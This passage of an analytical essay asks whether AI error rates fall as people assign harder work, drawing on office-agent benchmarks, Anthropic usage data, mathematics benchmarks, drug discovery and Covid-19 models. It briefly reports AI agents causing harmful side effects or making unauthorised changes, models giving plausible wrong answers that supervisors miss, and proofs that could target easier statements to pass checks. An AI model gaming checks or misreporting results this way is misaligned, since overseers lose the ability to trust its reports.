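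The boundary of charted work is most likely to move faster than the assignments when a system can make progress without waiting for events, for example by using a reliable theory, an accurate simulator or an easy check. It also helps if people try a new kind of task on a small scale before handing it over, and if developers get the results before the next kind of task arrives. Assignments are more likely to move faster than the boundary when outcomes take years, or when people trust a system with uncharted work because it looks similar to charted work.

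Erdil expects most of AI's future economic gains to come from tasks that current systems cannot perform. If he is right, known methods will be able to solve many more problems, but AI will also be assigned problems far beyond those it works on today. Today's error rates would then be of little use in predicting either change.

Problems can also move back out of reach of known methods while the task stays the same. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, heat records over land now fall several times more often than they would in a stable climate. Zhang and colleagues note that AI weather models also tend to do worse the further the test year is from their training years. A forecasting service that never took on a new kind of task would still face more unprecedented weather each decade. It can at least add this year's records to next year's training data, because it knows within days what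 the weather was.

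## What records of AI use show about error rates

Few users of general AI systems score the output against later results, as weather services do with their forecasts, so the evidence on error rates comes mainly from tests and from developers' analyses of transcripts. Transcripts are better than tests for checking whether harder assignments offset gains in ability, because tests measure the error rate on fixed tasks, while transcripts record the work people chose to hand over.

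### The same office tasks two years apart

WorkBench is a simulated office in which an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, manages email, a calendar, customer records, website statistics and a project board. A program scores each of the 690 tasks by checking whether the databases end up in the right state. In 2024 the best agent, which used GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and did something harmful, such as emailing the wrong person, in 26%. In *WorkBench Revisited*, Styles and Miller (2026) repeated the test in June 2026 with 24 models. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% of the tasks and did something harmful in 1.9%.

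Part of the improvement comes from Styles and Miller correcting faulty questions and answers in the test. GPT-4 scores 57% on the corrected version, so the failure rate on that version fell from 43% to about 2%. The tasks and answers have also been public since 2024, and newer models may have memorised some of them, so Styles and Miller call the trend an upper bound on real progress. They add that a real inbox has thousands of old messages, while the simulated one has 500.

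They also conclude that the strongest agents now fail almost entirely in harmless ways, but their own figures point the other way. Claude Fable 5 failed about 16 tasks, and about 13 of those failures had harmful side effects. For GPT-4 in 2024, the proportion was a little under half. Harmful failures have become much rarer overall, but a failure by the best agent is now more likely to do damage. (Sixteen failures are too few for a precise comparison, and the pattern doesn't hold for every model.)

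In one of the 2026 failures, the user asked the agent to book a meeting with a colleague if the colleague had any overdue tasks. The colleague had two tasks due that day and none overdue, but the agent booked the meeting anyway. This request was well charted, like everything else in WorkBench, which contains only ordinary office work with exact answers. WorkBench shows that agents have become much better at that kind of work.

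### Ratings by people who know the job

Most work has no exact answer. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), people with relevant job experience rated AI output on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They gave over 60,000 ratings to 41 models on a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 meant that a manager would accept the output without edits.

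Across all models, 60% of the answers reached that standard, and 27% were better than an average worker's. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models improved from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to above 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Newer models gained about as much on long tasks as on short ones.

A task ten times as long had a success rate only 6.6 percentage points lower. When Mertens and colleagues reanalysed METR's data on software and research tasks, they found that success fell four times as steeply with task length. They think this may be because METR's tasks are narrower and have more definite answers.

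Longer assignments can't easily cancel out progress when the slope is this gentle. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, which amounts to about 47-fold growth over those 15 months. To keep the error rate constant, users would have had to replace tasks of an hour and a half with tasks of about 70 hours. If harder assignments do offset progress in this sort of work, they must be harder in some way other than length.

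The study can't show whether they are, because its design favoured charted problems. The tasks came from existing occupations, each prompt contained all the information needed, and the researchers kept only examples workers considered realistic and representative. A fire officer would probably not have called the damaged skyscraper representative of the job. The raters also judged each text without seeing its consequences. A rater could tell that a manager would accept a training plan, but not whether the staff would learn from it.

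Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 if progress continues at its recent pace. This forecast covers the same kinds of task, not whatever people assign by then.

### Tasks that users expected to work

Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index was the first edition to estimate how often Claude succeeds in actual use. The sample was a million chats and a million API transcripts from November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the work.

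Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that required less than a high school education and at 66% of those that required a college degree. The third premise implies a gap in this direction, but the gap is small, and the schooling a task requires is a poor measure of how charted it is.

METR's tests put the 50% time horizon of Sonnet 4.5 at about 2 hours. In Anthropic's data, the success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours on the API and about 19 hours in chat. Anthropic gives two reasons for the difference: users can split a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way, and they bring tasks "they're more confident will work".

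This selection effect lowers the deployed error rate, because these users kept back the tasks they expected to go badly, whereas other doctors sent the skilled surgeon their riskiest patients. Suppose a system can complete 40 of 100 long tasks, and users correctly recognise 40 of the 60 it can't do. They keep those 40 back and hand over the other 60 tasks, and the system fails at 20 of them. Its error rate is 33%, although it would have failed at 60% of the full set.

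Such selection lowers the error rate at any given time but needn't change the trend. If users sort tasks equally well for every new model, the error rate in deployment can fall along with the rate on a fixed set of tasks. It would hold steady or rise only if users became less careful or the newly feasible tasks were harder to sort. The latter is realistic for uncharted work, because users get so little feedback on it.

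Selection also leaves many errors. Anthropic had estimated that widespread use of AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US productivity growth. After accounting for failures, it lowered the estimate to 1.2 points based on chat tasks and 1.0 based on API tasks, which are typically harder. Anthropic nevertheless expects Claude's ability to grow faster than the difficulty of its work, so that it succeeds more often even as it receives harder tasks.

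### More valuable coding work with fewer failures

The prediction has held so far for coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The average session's estimated value, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27%. Success rates in sessions that produced code also rose, both for people in software occupations and for everyone else.

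The mix of work changed too. Sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of the total, while writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. If repairs fail more often than other work, this shift alone would have raised the success rate. But it doesn't account for the whole rise in value, because building, operating and fixing software each became more valuable by about a third or more.

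The study also found that results depended on the person giving the instructions. Among sessions of the same kind and similar value, those by apparent novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for people with at least an intermediate grasp of the task. Job titles mattered much less than this grasp of the task. An accountant who knew exactly what a program had to check counted as an expert even without coding experience.

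Better agents could therefore affect the error rate by leading users to ask for work outside their own field. An accountant who asks for a bookkeeping tool knows what a correct result looks like. If the tool works so well that she next asks for a medical one, she is a novice. The medical tool may be no harder for the agent to write, but she is less able to specify it or notice what is wrong. Anthropic's data don't show how often people move outside their own field in this way.

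Anthropic has seen an even larger improvement in its own staff's use of Claude. It classes their sessions as trivial, routine, substantial or open-ended, where open-ended means the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's success rate on open-ended problems reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that success on the hardest internal tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

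These sessions come closer to uncharted work than anything in WorkBench. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. In about two hours, Claude tested one setting after another, found the obscure option responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. The failure may have been new, but each test gave a quick, clear result, so the case resembles the mathematician's theorem more than the first weeks of an epidemic.

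The overall error rate also depends on how much of the hardest work people assign, so even a 50-point gain on that work doesn't determine it. In the illustration below, only the success rates on open-ended work come from Anthropic.

| | November 2025 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on open-ended work | 26% | 76% |
| Success on all other work | 90% | 95% |
| Share of sessions that are open-ended | 10% | 60% |
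| Overall success | 83.6% | 83.6% |

In this example, Claude improves at both kinds of work, but the overall success rate stays the same because open-ended work grows from a tenth of all sessions to more than half in six months. If its share had grown only to 20%, overall success would have reached 91%. Progress this fast is hard to offset unless people change what they assign very quickly.

### Who decides that a task succeeded

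In all of these Anthropic studies, a Claude model judged success. This lets researchers analyse huge numbers of conversations without reading them, but a model with only the transcript can miss an error that neither the user nor the model being judged noticed.

The trend in measured success would be less reliable if failures became more plausible as models improved than if the judge missed errors at a constant rate. Suppose a model succeeds in 60 of 100 sessions and the judge also accepts 10 of the 40 failures, so the measured success rate is 70%. If the next model also succeeds in 60 sessions but writes more convincingly, and the judge accepts 20 of its failures, the measured rate rises to 80%. Anthropic's data doesn't show that this happened, but Zhou and colleagues found that newer models gave more of the plausible wrong answers that human supervisors overlook.

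The June study partly guards against this with a stricter measure, verified success. A session meets it only if the judge considers it successful and finds at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passed test, finished code that the user saved to the project or the user's explicit confirmation. Among users with at least intermediate knowledge, more than 90% of sessions were at least partly successful, but only about 30% were verified successes. The true success rate could be anywhere in between, since a good session may leave no hard evidence. Even a verified success doesn't show that the code proved useful later, because Anthropic doesn't observe whether anyone went on to use it.

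Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. It chooses which figures to publish, and outsiders can't read the private transcripts to check them. It has published some unflattering results, including its reduced productivity estimates, so there is no particular reason to think it has hidden a rise in errors. Its internal success rates come from staff who helped build the system and know it unusually well, so other companies may not see the same improvement.

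The third reason for caution is that code is easy to test. A programmer can run a program and often see within seconds whether it works, while Anthropic says that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Quick tests help developers train better coding models, help agents correct themselves and help users decide what to delegate next. If charted work improves first, the error rate in coding should therefore fall, but a fall there is weak evidence about work that lacks such tests.

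### Accuracy without reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released over about two years. They used GAIA, a set of 165 open-ended tasks such as web research, and 26 customer-service tasks from the τ-bench benchmark. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but overall reliability improved only slightly.

Reliability here means something other than a low error rate. One component, outcome consistency, comes from running each task five times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the score for that task is

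(2*p* − 1)².

An agent scores 1 for consistency if it always succeeds or always fails, so one that improves from no successes to three in five drops from 1 to 0.04. The overall score also measures how well an agent copes with faults and rephrased instructions, and how well its stated confidence predicts success. This score can improve slowly even while the error rate falls rapidly.

Two agents with the same accuracy on a test can have very different error rates in deployment if one is more consistent. Suppose each succeeds 80% of the time on 100 recurring tasks, but the first always completes the same 80, while the second has an 80% chance on every task each time. If a user tries each task once and keeps assigning those that worked, the first agent will have no further failures, while the second will continue to fail on about 20% of its attempts.

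Users also need to know which answers to trust. Recent models were better calibrated. Their confidence also generally became better at distinguishing successes from failures on the customer-service tasks, but not on GAIA, where it became worse for some of the newest models. Overall reliability improved moderately on the customer-service tasks and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that structured tasks may make consistent behaviour easier, while open-ended ones allow more kinds of failure. That fits the concern about uncharted work, but they caution that other differences between the benchmarks could explain the result. They can't separate these explanations with only two benchmarks and one agent design for each.

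Rule violations in the customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking without authorisation, were however much less common with the newest models. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Scattered and repeated mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what mistakes consist of. They gave models the same question many times and divided the error into two parts:

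error = bias² + variance.

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and partly variance if its answers vary. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. In every setting, this share grew as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

Error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so a rise in it can't show that models make more mistakes on harder work as they improve. Suppose a small model has a total error of 40, made up of 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a larger one has a total error of 10, made up of 4 from bias and 6 from variance. Error-incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, even though the larger model has less of both kinds of error. In their blog post on the paper, Hägele and colleagues say they care about what errors "look like, rather than how frequently they occur".

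The researchers revised that post after critics objected that "incoherence" suggests confused behaviour in general. An almost perfect model could score high on the measure, while a broken one that always gives the same answer would score zero. The critics also thought the paper overstated its results on model size. In the Qwen3 family of models, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers replied that error-incoherence clearly increased with intelligence in their other experiments, and that the relationship was complex. The larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions.

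The finding about long reasoning is also open to question, because models reason for longer on harder questions and difficulty might explain the scatter. Hägele and colleagues controlled for this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question, and still found more scatter in the longer ones. A critic replied that, for some questions, a long argument may make more wrong answers plausible than a short one can, in which case the pattern would come from the questions and not from the models.

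Dividing errors into bias and variance helps in deciding how to reduce them. Averaging several attempts shrinks variance in proportion to their number but leaves bias unchanged. Someone who needs a proof can let a system try a hundred times. A city planning a motorway can collect a hundred pieces of advice, but it can build the motorway only once. If all the advice lacks the same data, averaging it won't remove the resulting bias.

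### The premises compared with the record

The first premise has good support, though the records don't show that greater capability causes people to delegate more. In the autonomy study, Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical stretch stayed at about 45 seconds. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust and ambition contributed. Newer users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among the most experienced. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

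Evidence for the second premise is much weaker. Coding tasks became more valuable, and the average API task was worth $50.7 an hour in February 2026 after a steady rise, according to PPC Land. But higher value doesn't show that the tasks were more novel. On Claude.ai, the ten most common work tasks grew from 21% to 24% of use between January and November 2025, which suggests that use became slightly more concentrated on familiar work. None of these studies classifies tasks by whether similar cases exist, how soon the user will learn the result or whether conditions have changed. Anthropic already asks Claude a standard set of questions about each sampled conversation and could add these three.

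Most measures are consistent with the third premise. Success is somewhat lower on tasks that require more schooling, and reliability has improved less on open-ended tasks than on structured ones. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which may help it avoid some failures, although Anthropic can't tell whether it asks at the right moments. People appear to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest API tasks but only 67% on complex ones, so they may be less likely to catch mistakes in complex work before they take effect.

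In the best available records of assigned work, success rose even as the work became more valuable. In coding, ability has so far grown faster than the difficulty of the assignments. A policy adviser's chat with Claude in the same months may also count as a success in the data because it ended with a clear memo and a satisfied user, even though the policy may not have taken effect yet.

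## Scientific research at the limits of knowledge

Mathematics shows how AI does on new problems when feedback is still available. Mathematicians work on questions that nobody has answered, and a computer can check a proof on the day someone finishes it, whereas a government may wait ten years to learn whether a policy memo was right. In the empirical sciences, feedback is slower than in mathematics and often misleading.

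### From solved tests to open problems

FrontierMath is a collection of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. The problems in Tier 4, its hardest part, have known answers. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro 13% on a later run, and 17% for problems it solved in at least one of two runs. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). (Epoch had corrected the set by then and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the first and last scores aren't for exactly the same problems.)

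Epoch already had a harder set of problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested Astra and four other models on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose those he considered most interesting and difficult. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two, and the other models solved none.

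On whichever test was hardest at the time, the best model's failure rate was 95% in July 2025 and 97% in September 2026. Test designers choose hard problems because a test that every model passes can't rank them, so the 97% isn't evidence about the work that ordinary users assign. But developers do assign open problems to their models, for a similar reason. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI expanded its trials on such problems after its existing mathematics tests had become too easy for its models.

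Repeated attempts suggest that Astra's difficulties aren't spread evenly across problems. When Adamczewski and Bloom gave it more tries and often more money, it solved two conjectures every time, three others only sometimes, and none of 56 others in 172 attempts. More attempts would help most with problems like the three it solved only sometimes.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

One of the three was Erdős's problem 1, which dates from 1931. The problem is to find how small the largest number can be in a set of *n* whole numbers if no two different selections from the set have the same sum. Doubling each time, as in {1, 2, 4, 8}, gives a largest number of 2^(*n*−1), or half of 2^*n*, and mathematicians had found sets that lowered this to about 0.22 × 2^*n*. Erdős conjectured that the largest number could never fall below some fixed fraction of 2^*n*. Astra disproved this by showing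 that for any fraction, however small, some large enough set goes below it.

All the models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The checker rejects a proof if the statement it proves differs at all from a trusted copy of the conjecture, or if it uses any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. It also rechecks the whole proof with Lean's core in a separate environment. Without these checks, a model could prove an easier statement that resembled the conjecture, or change a definition to make the conjecture trivial. People still have to check that the trusted copy expresses what Erdős meant.

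Astra's 66 other attempts in the fixed-budget run produced no verified proof within the limit. These count as failures, but none gave anyone a wrong answer to rely on. The error rate is therefore 97% among attempts and close to zero among accepted proofs. The benchmark run cost about $20,000, or $10,000 per solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom call arguably modest for an important open problem. All attempts together cost over $220,000 and produced five solutions.

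The check can also reject good mathematics, because a model that finds a correct argument may run out of money before it finishes translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an OpenAI model's earlier disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the written proof could cite.

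### How new an open problem is

A problem listed as open may be less uncharted than it looks, because someone may already have published a solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts how Bloom corrected him. Bloom's website listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers with solutions that he had missed.

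More often, a problem is unsolved even though the methods for solving it exist. In August 2026 OpenAI presented ten new results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The results may still be correct, and this complaint about credit also supports the view that a more able system brings new problems within reach of known methods. Adamczewski and Bloom expect solutions to their 68 conjectures to contain important new ideas, though they warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to an old method.

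Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had already solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in the Erdős set by 29 October, many of them in a single release by OpenAI.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. If each family answered one of the problems, the model produced publishable results for about 9% of them. The true success rate could be higher because, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. Some results solve a problem only in part.

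Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release of AI mathematics manuscripts came with a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts, repairing proofs in some and clarifying hypotheses or correcting statements in others.

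Three withdrawals out of 722 is 0.4%, but that counts only what OpenAI found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. There are about 216 of these if each family has one main result. Their error rate won't be known until experts have read the proofs, but 5% would mean about 11 wrong results and 20% about 43.

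For the second round of First Proof, a test that uses unpublished problems from mathematicians' own research, thirty experts refereed 39 AI submissions. At the same rate, 722 manuscripts would need about 555 referees. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it is hard to establish whether such proofs are correct without expert review. A field can have a reliable way to check its results and still fall behind if AI produces them faster than people can check them. The second condition for a charted problem is then less fully met, even though the mathematics is no harder.

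Lean can confirm a formal proof without confirming the written paper that accompanies it. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean version. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean version doesn't match the paper, according to *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* in the Hindustan Times. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But a mathematician who reads only the paper is relying on an argument that Lean never checked.

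In late October OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI is withholding it while five physicists judge whether it is correct.

### Better tests of less likely hypotheses

A positive result can be a fluke. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, John Ioannidis (2005) calculated how often a field should expect such flukes. Suppose the field's researchers test *R* true hypotheses for every false one, so that *R* is the prior odds that a hypothesis is true. An experiment's power is the probability that it detects a true effect. The probability that it reports an effect when the hypothesis is false is *α*, which researchers usually set at 0.05.

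For every false hypothesis, there are then on average power × *R* true positive findings and *α* false ones. The share of positive findings that are true is

(power × *R*)/(power × *R* + *α*).

Now suppose researchers get a better instrument and use it to test much less likely hypotheses.

| | Older instrument, likely hypotheses | Better instrument, long shots |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior odds *R* | 1 | 0.01 |
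| Power | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| True hypotheses tested | 5,000 | 100 |
| False hypotheses tested | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| True positive findings | 4,000 | 95 |
| False positive findings | 250 | 500 |
| Share of positive findings that are true | 94% | 16% |
| Share of all verdicts that are wrong | 12.5% | 5% |

The better instrument misses fewer real effects, but five in six of its positive findings are false. Its extra statistical power would have offset a fall in the prior odds from 1 to 0.84, but no larger fall. Even perfect power would raise the share of positive findings that are true only from 16% to 17%.

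The last row of the table shows the opposite trend. Nearly all the long shots are false, and the experiments usually reject them, so fewer verdicts are wrong overall. Which figure matters depends on how people use the results. A company that develops a product from each positive finding will care about the 16%.

AI could improve these odds by screening hypotheses and repeating experiments. If it screened out nine in ten of the false hypotheses before anyone tested them, *R* would rise to 0.1 and the share of true findings to 66%. Repeating the experiments would help even more, because each positive result multiplies the odds by power/*α*, or 19. Without any screening, an unlikely hypothesis that passes two tests is true 78% of the time, and one that passes three is true 99% of the time. Cheap, fast experiments are valuable because they make this repetition practical. But the tests' errors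 must be independent, so an AI system that repeats the same flawed analysis three times gains nothing.

AI could also make the problem worse. Ioannidis considered what happens when several teams test the same hypothesis and a single positive result counts as a finding. With ten teams, a false hypothesis produces at least one positive result 40% of the time. In the first column of the table, the share of findings that are true would fall from 94% to 71%. One AI system would have the same effect if it tried ten independent analyses and reported only a positive result.

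### Better tools and fewer drugs per dollar

The pharmaceutical industry's research tools have improved for decades. Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. During part of that time, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose about 800-fold, and DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster.

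Scannell and colleagues offered several explanations for this apparent case of harder problems outpacing better tools, and not all of them involve harder science. A new drug must improve on every good drug that came before it, many of which are now cheap. Regulators have become more cautious. Companies spent freely when money was plentiful. They also came to rely on screening huge numbers of molecules against a single protein, which may be a poor guide to what happens in a patient. Scannell and colleagues thought that running out of easy biological targets mattered less than competition from older drugs.

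If regulators require larger trials, each approved drug costs more even when the same share of candidates fails, so the decline in output per dollar doesn't show that error rates rose. The decline may also have been temporary. Ringel, Scannell and colleagues (2020) reported in *Breaking Eroom's Law* that it had stopped around 2010, and partly credited better information about which targets to pursue.

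The explanation about screening is the most relevant to AI. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) models drug discovery as a search through many candidates with an imperfect test. In the model, a small improvement in how well the test predicts effects in patients could be worth more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many candidates. The faster tools produced plenty of feedback, but in a different setting from the one in which doctors would use the drug.

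Early results for drugs discovered with AI fit this account. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted trials up to the end of 2023. In the first phase, which mainly tests safety, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded, compared with a historical rate of 40–65%. In the second phase, which tests whether the drug works against the disease, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs.

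Developers can learn from records of many earlier molecules what makes one safe and easy for the body to absorb, but whether blocking a particular protein will help patients with a particular disease is often a new question. Still, with only ten molecules in the second phase, the true success rate could be between about 12% and 74%. Companies may also have used AI mostly on well-understood targets, which would make the early results better than AI's results on new targets.

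### AI systems as researchers

An AI system that does research on AI gets quicker feedback than a drug developer, because it can run an experiment in minutes or hours. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 AI research tasks, such as making a program run faster or improving a small model. Each task came with a working but deliberately poor solution and a program that scored every improvement. The models had between 2 and 12 hours and made three attempts at each task.

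The models were good at producing changes that worked. But AI reviewers judged only 3 of the 252 best solutions (one for each model and task) to be new approaches. Most of the others adapted or combined established techniques. This suggests that the models' scores come mostly from applying known methods, though it doesn't show that they couldn't have invented something new, since a known technique can earn a high score. The models' notes from earlier attempts usually helped them, but sometimes they carried a wrong conclusion from those notes into the next attempt.

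Anthropic gave its agents a more open question in April 2026, which was roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did alone, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did after training on correct answers. The share of the gap that a method recovers is

(result − floor)/(ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

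The result did not transfer cleanly to the much larger models that Anthropic puts into production. The agents had quick, clear feedback throughout, but it came from small models, and the conditions changed when Anthropic applied the method elsewhere. The score of 97% therefore showed that the agents had succeeded at the assigned task, but it was a poor guide to how well the method would work in production, which was the reason for assigning the task. This is one project, and the human researchers' method might have transferred no better. Anthropic could at least test the method on a larger model and get an answer much sooner than a drug company does from a trial.

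Researchers also have to decide what to try next when they have no score to guide them. Anthropic selected 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked several models what they would have done. Another Claude model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the suggestion of the best November 2025 model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026 the figure was 64%. Because Anthropic selected moments when the researcher had chosen badly, the results don't fairly compare models with people, but they are some evidence that the models' judgement improved, as their success on open-ended coding did.

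Kirgis and colleagues used a harsher test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers, then asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering, but the authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

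With only two cases, the agents' true success rate could still be high. Even at 78%, both attempts would be rejected about one time in twenty. An important difference from Anthropic's test is that the agents had no score to improve and had to satisfy people who had already worked on the question themselves. That work helped those people recognise an inadequate answer, an advantage no reader has when a question is new to everyone.

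## Emergencies and policies without precedent

A hospital in an epidemic has to decide today who gets its last beds, and a government in a crisis may have to choose a policy before anyone knows how the public will respond. Neither can wait for somebody to check the answer, as mathematicians can with a doubtful proof. An AI's work on such decisions should therefore be compared with what people would have achieved in the same time and with the same information.

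### Covid-19 models in 2020 and 2021

In spring 2020, researchers rushed to build models that would diagnose Covid-19 or predict which patients would become seriously ill. Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, reviewed these models as they appeared and had found 66 by 7 April. They rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias and recommended none for use. A high risk of bias means that a study's methods probably made its model look better than it was.

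The 2021 update of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* covered 232 models. The final version covered 731 new models or tests of existing ones and focused on the 606 that predicted who would catch the disease or how patients would fare. Of those, 29 (about 5%) had a low risk of bias and 545 had a high one. According to *The Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Imaging of COVID-19 Patients*, a separate review by Roberts and colleagues of models that read chest X-rays and CT scans found none robust enough for routine clinical use, because the datasets were too small or too mixed and the testing was insufficient.

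Some of the faults were avoidable. One team tested its scan-reading model on Covid-19 patients from China and comparison patients from the United States. The model scored 0.996 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, but a model that recognised only which country a scan came from could have done as well. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites later work in which X-ray systems relied on such incidental features and failed in new hospitals. Another team built its model with data on 105 children, 8 of them severely ill, and reported a perfect score on those same children.

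Other faults arose because the studies were done so early. Many left out patients who were still ill. Suppose a hospital has admitted 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have died, 200 have gone home and 700 are still in bed. If researchers ignore the 700, the death rate appears to be 33%. If 70 of the 700 later die, the true rate is 17%. A good statistician would have accounted for the 700, but could not have known in March how many of them would die.

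Covid-19 cases were scarce, so three models used the insurance-style records of 1.5 million Americans, none of which included Covid-19. The models predicted hospital admission for pneumonia and similar illnesses as a stand-in for Covid-19, and nobody could yet check how good a stand-in it was.

A more capable AI system in 2020 would probably have chosen better comparison patients and tested its model on new patients. The reviews therefore reflect hurried research as well as uncharted problems, and they overstate how badly a careful system would have done. They also don't contain an error rate. Wynants and colleagues judged how researchers had built and tested the models, not whether doctors, who had also trained on other diseases, did better with the same patients.

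The problem became better charted within about a year. Once tests for the virus were widely available, hospitals had much less need for a model to diagnose it. By April 2021, long after hospitals had made the decisions of spring 2020, researchers could use the records of 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries to test models that predicted how patients would fare.

### Forecasts in ten minutes

General AI systems can now forecast events without a model built for the purpose. They read the news, look up how often similar events have happened and give a probability. The Metaculus Cup is a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. One question in the competition was whether that year's hantavirus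 outbreak would reach at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship MV Hondius.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute lists the same weakness. In a Metaculus tournament in early 2026, professionals still narrowly beat a field of 173 bots over 297 questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with an AI company, describes recent tournaments as more like exhibition matches than strict head-to-head contests. It is plausible that AI roughly matches the best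 human forecasters, but the tournaments don't establish that it is better.

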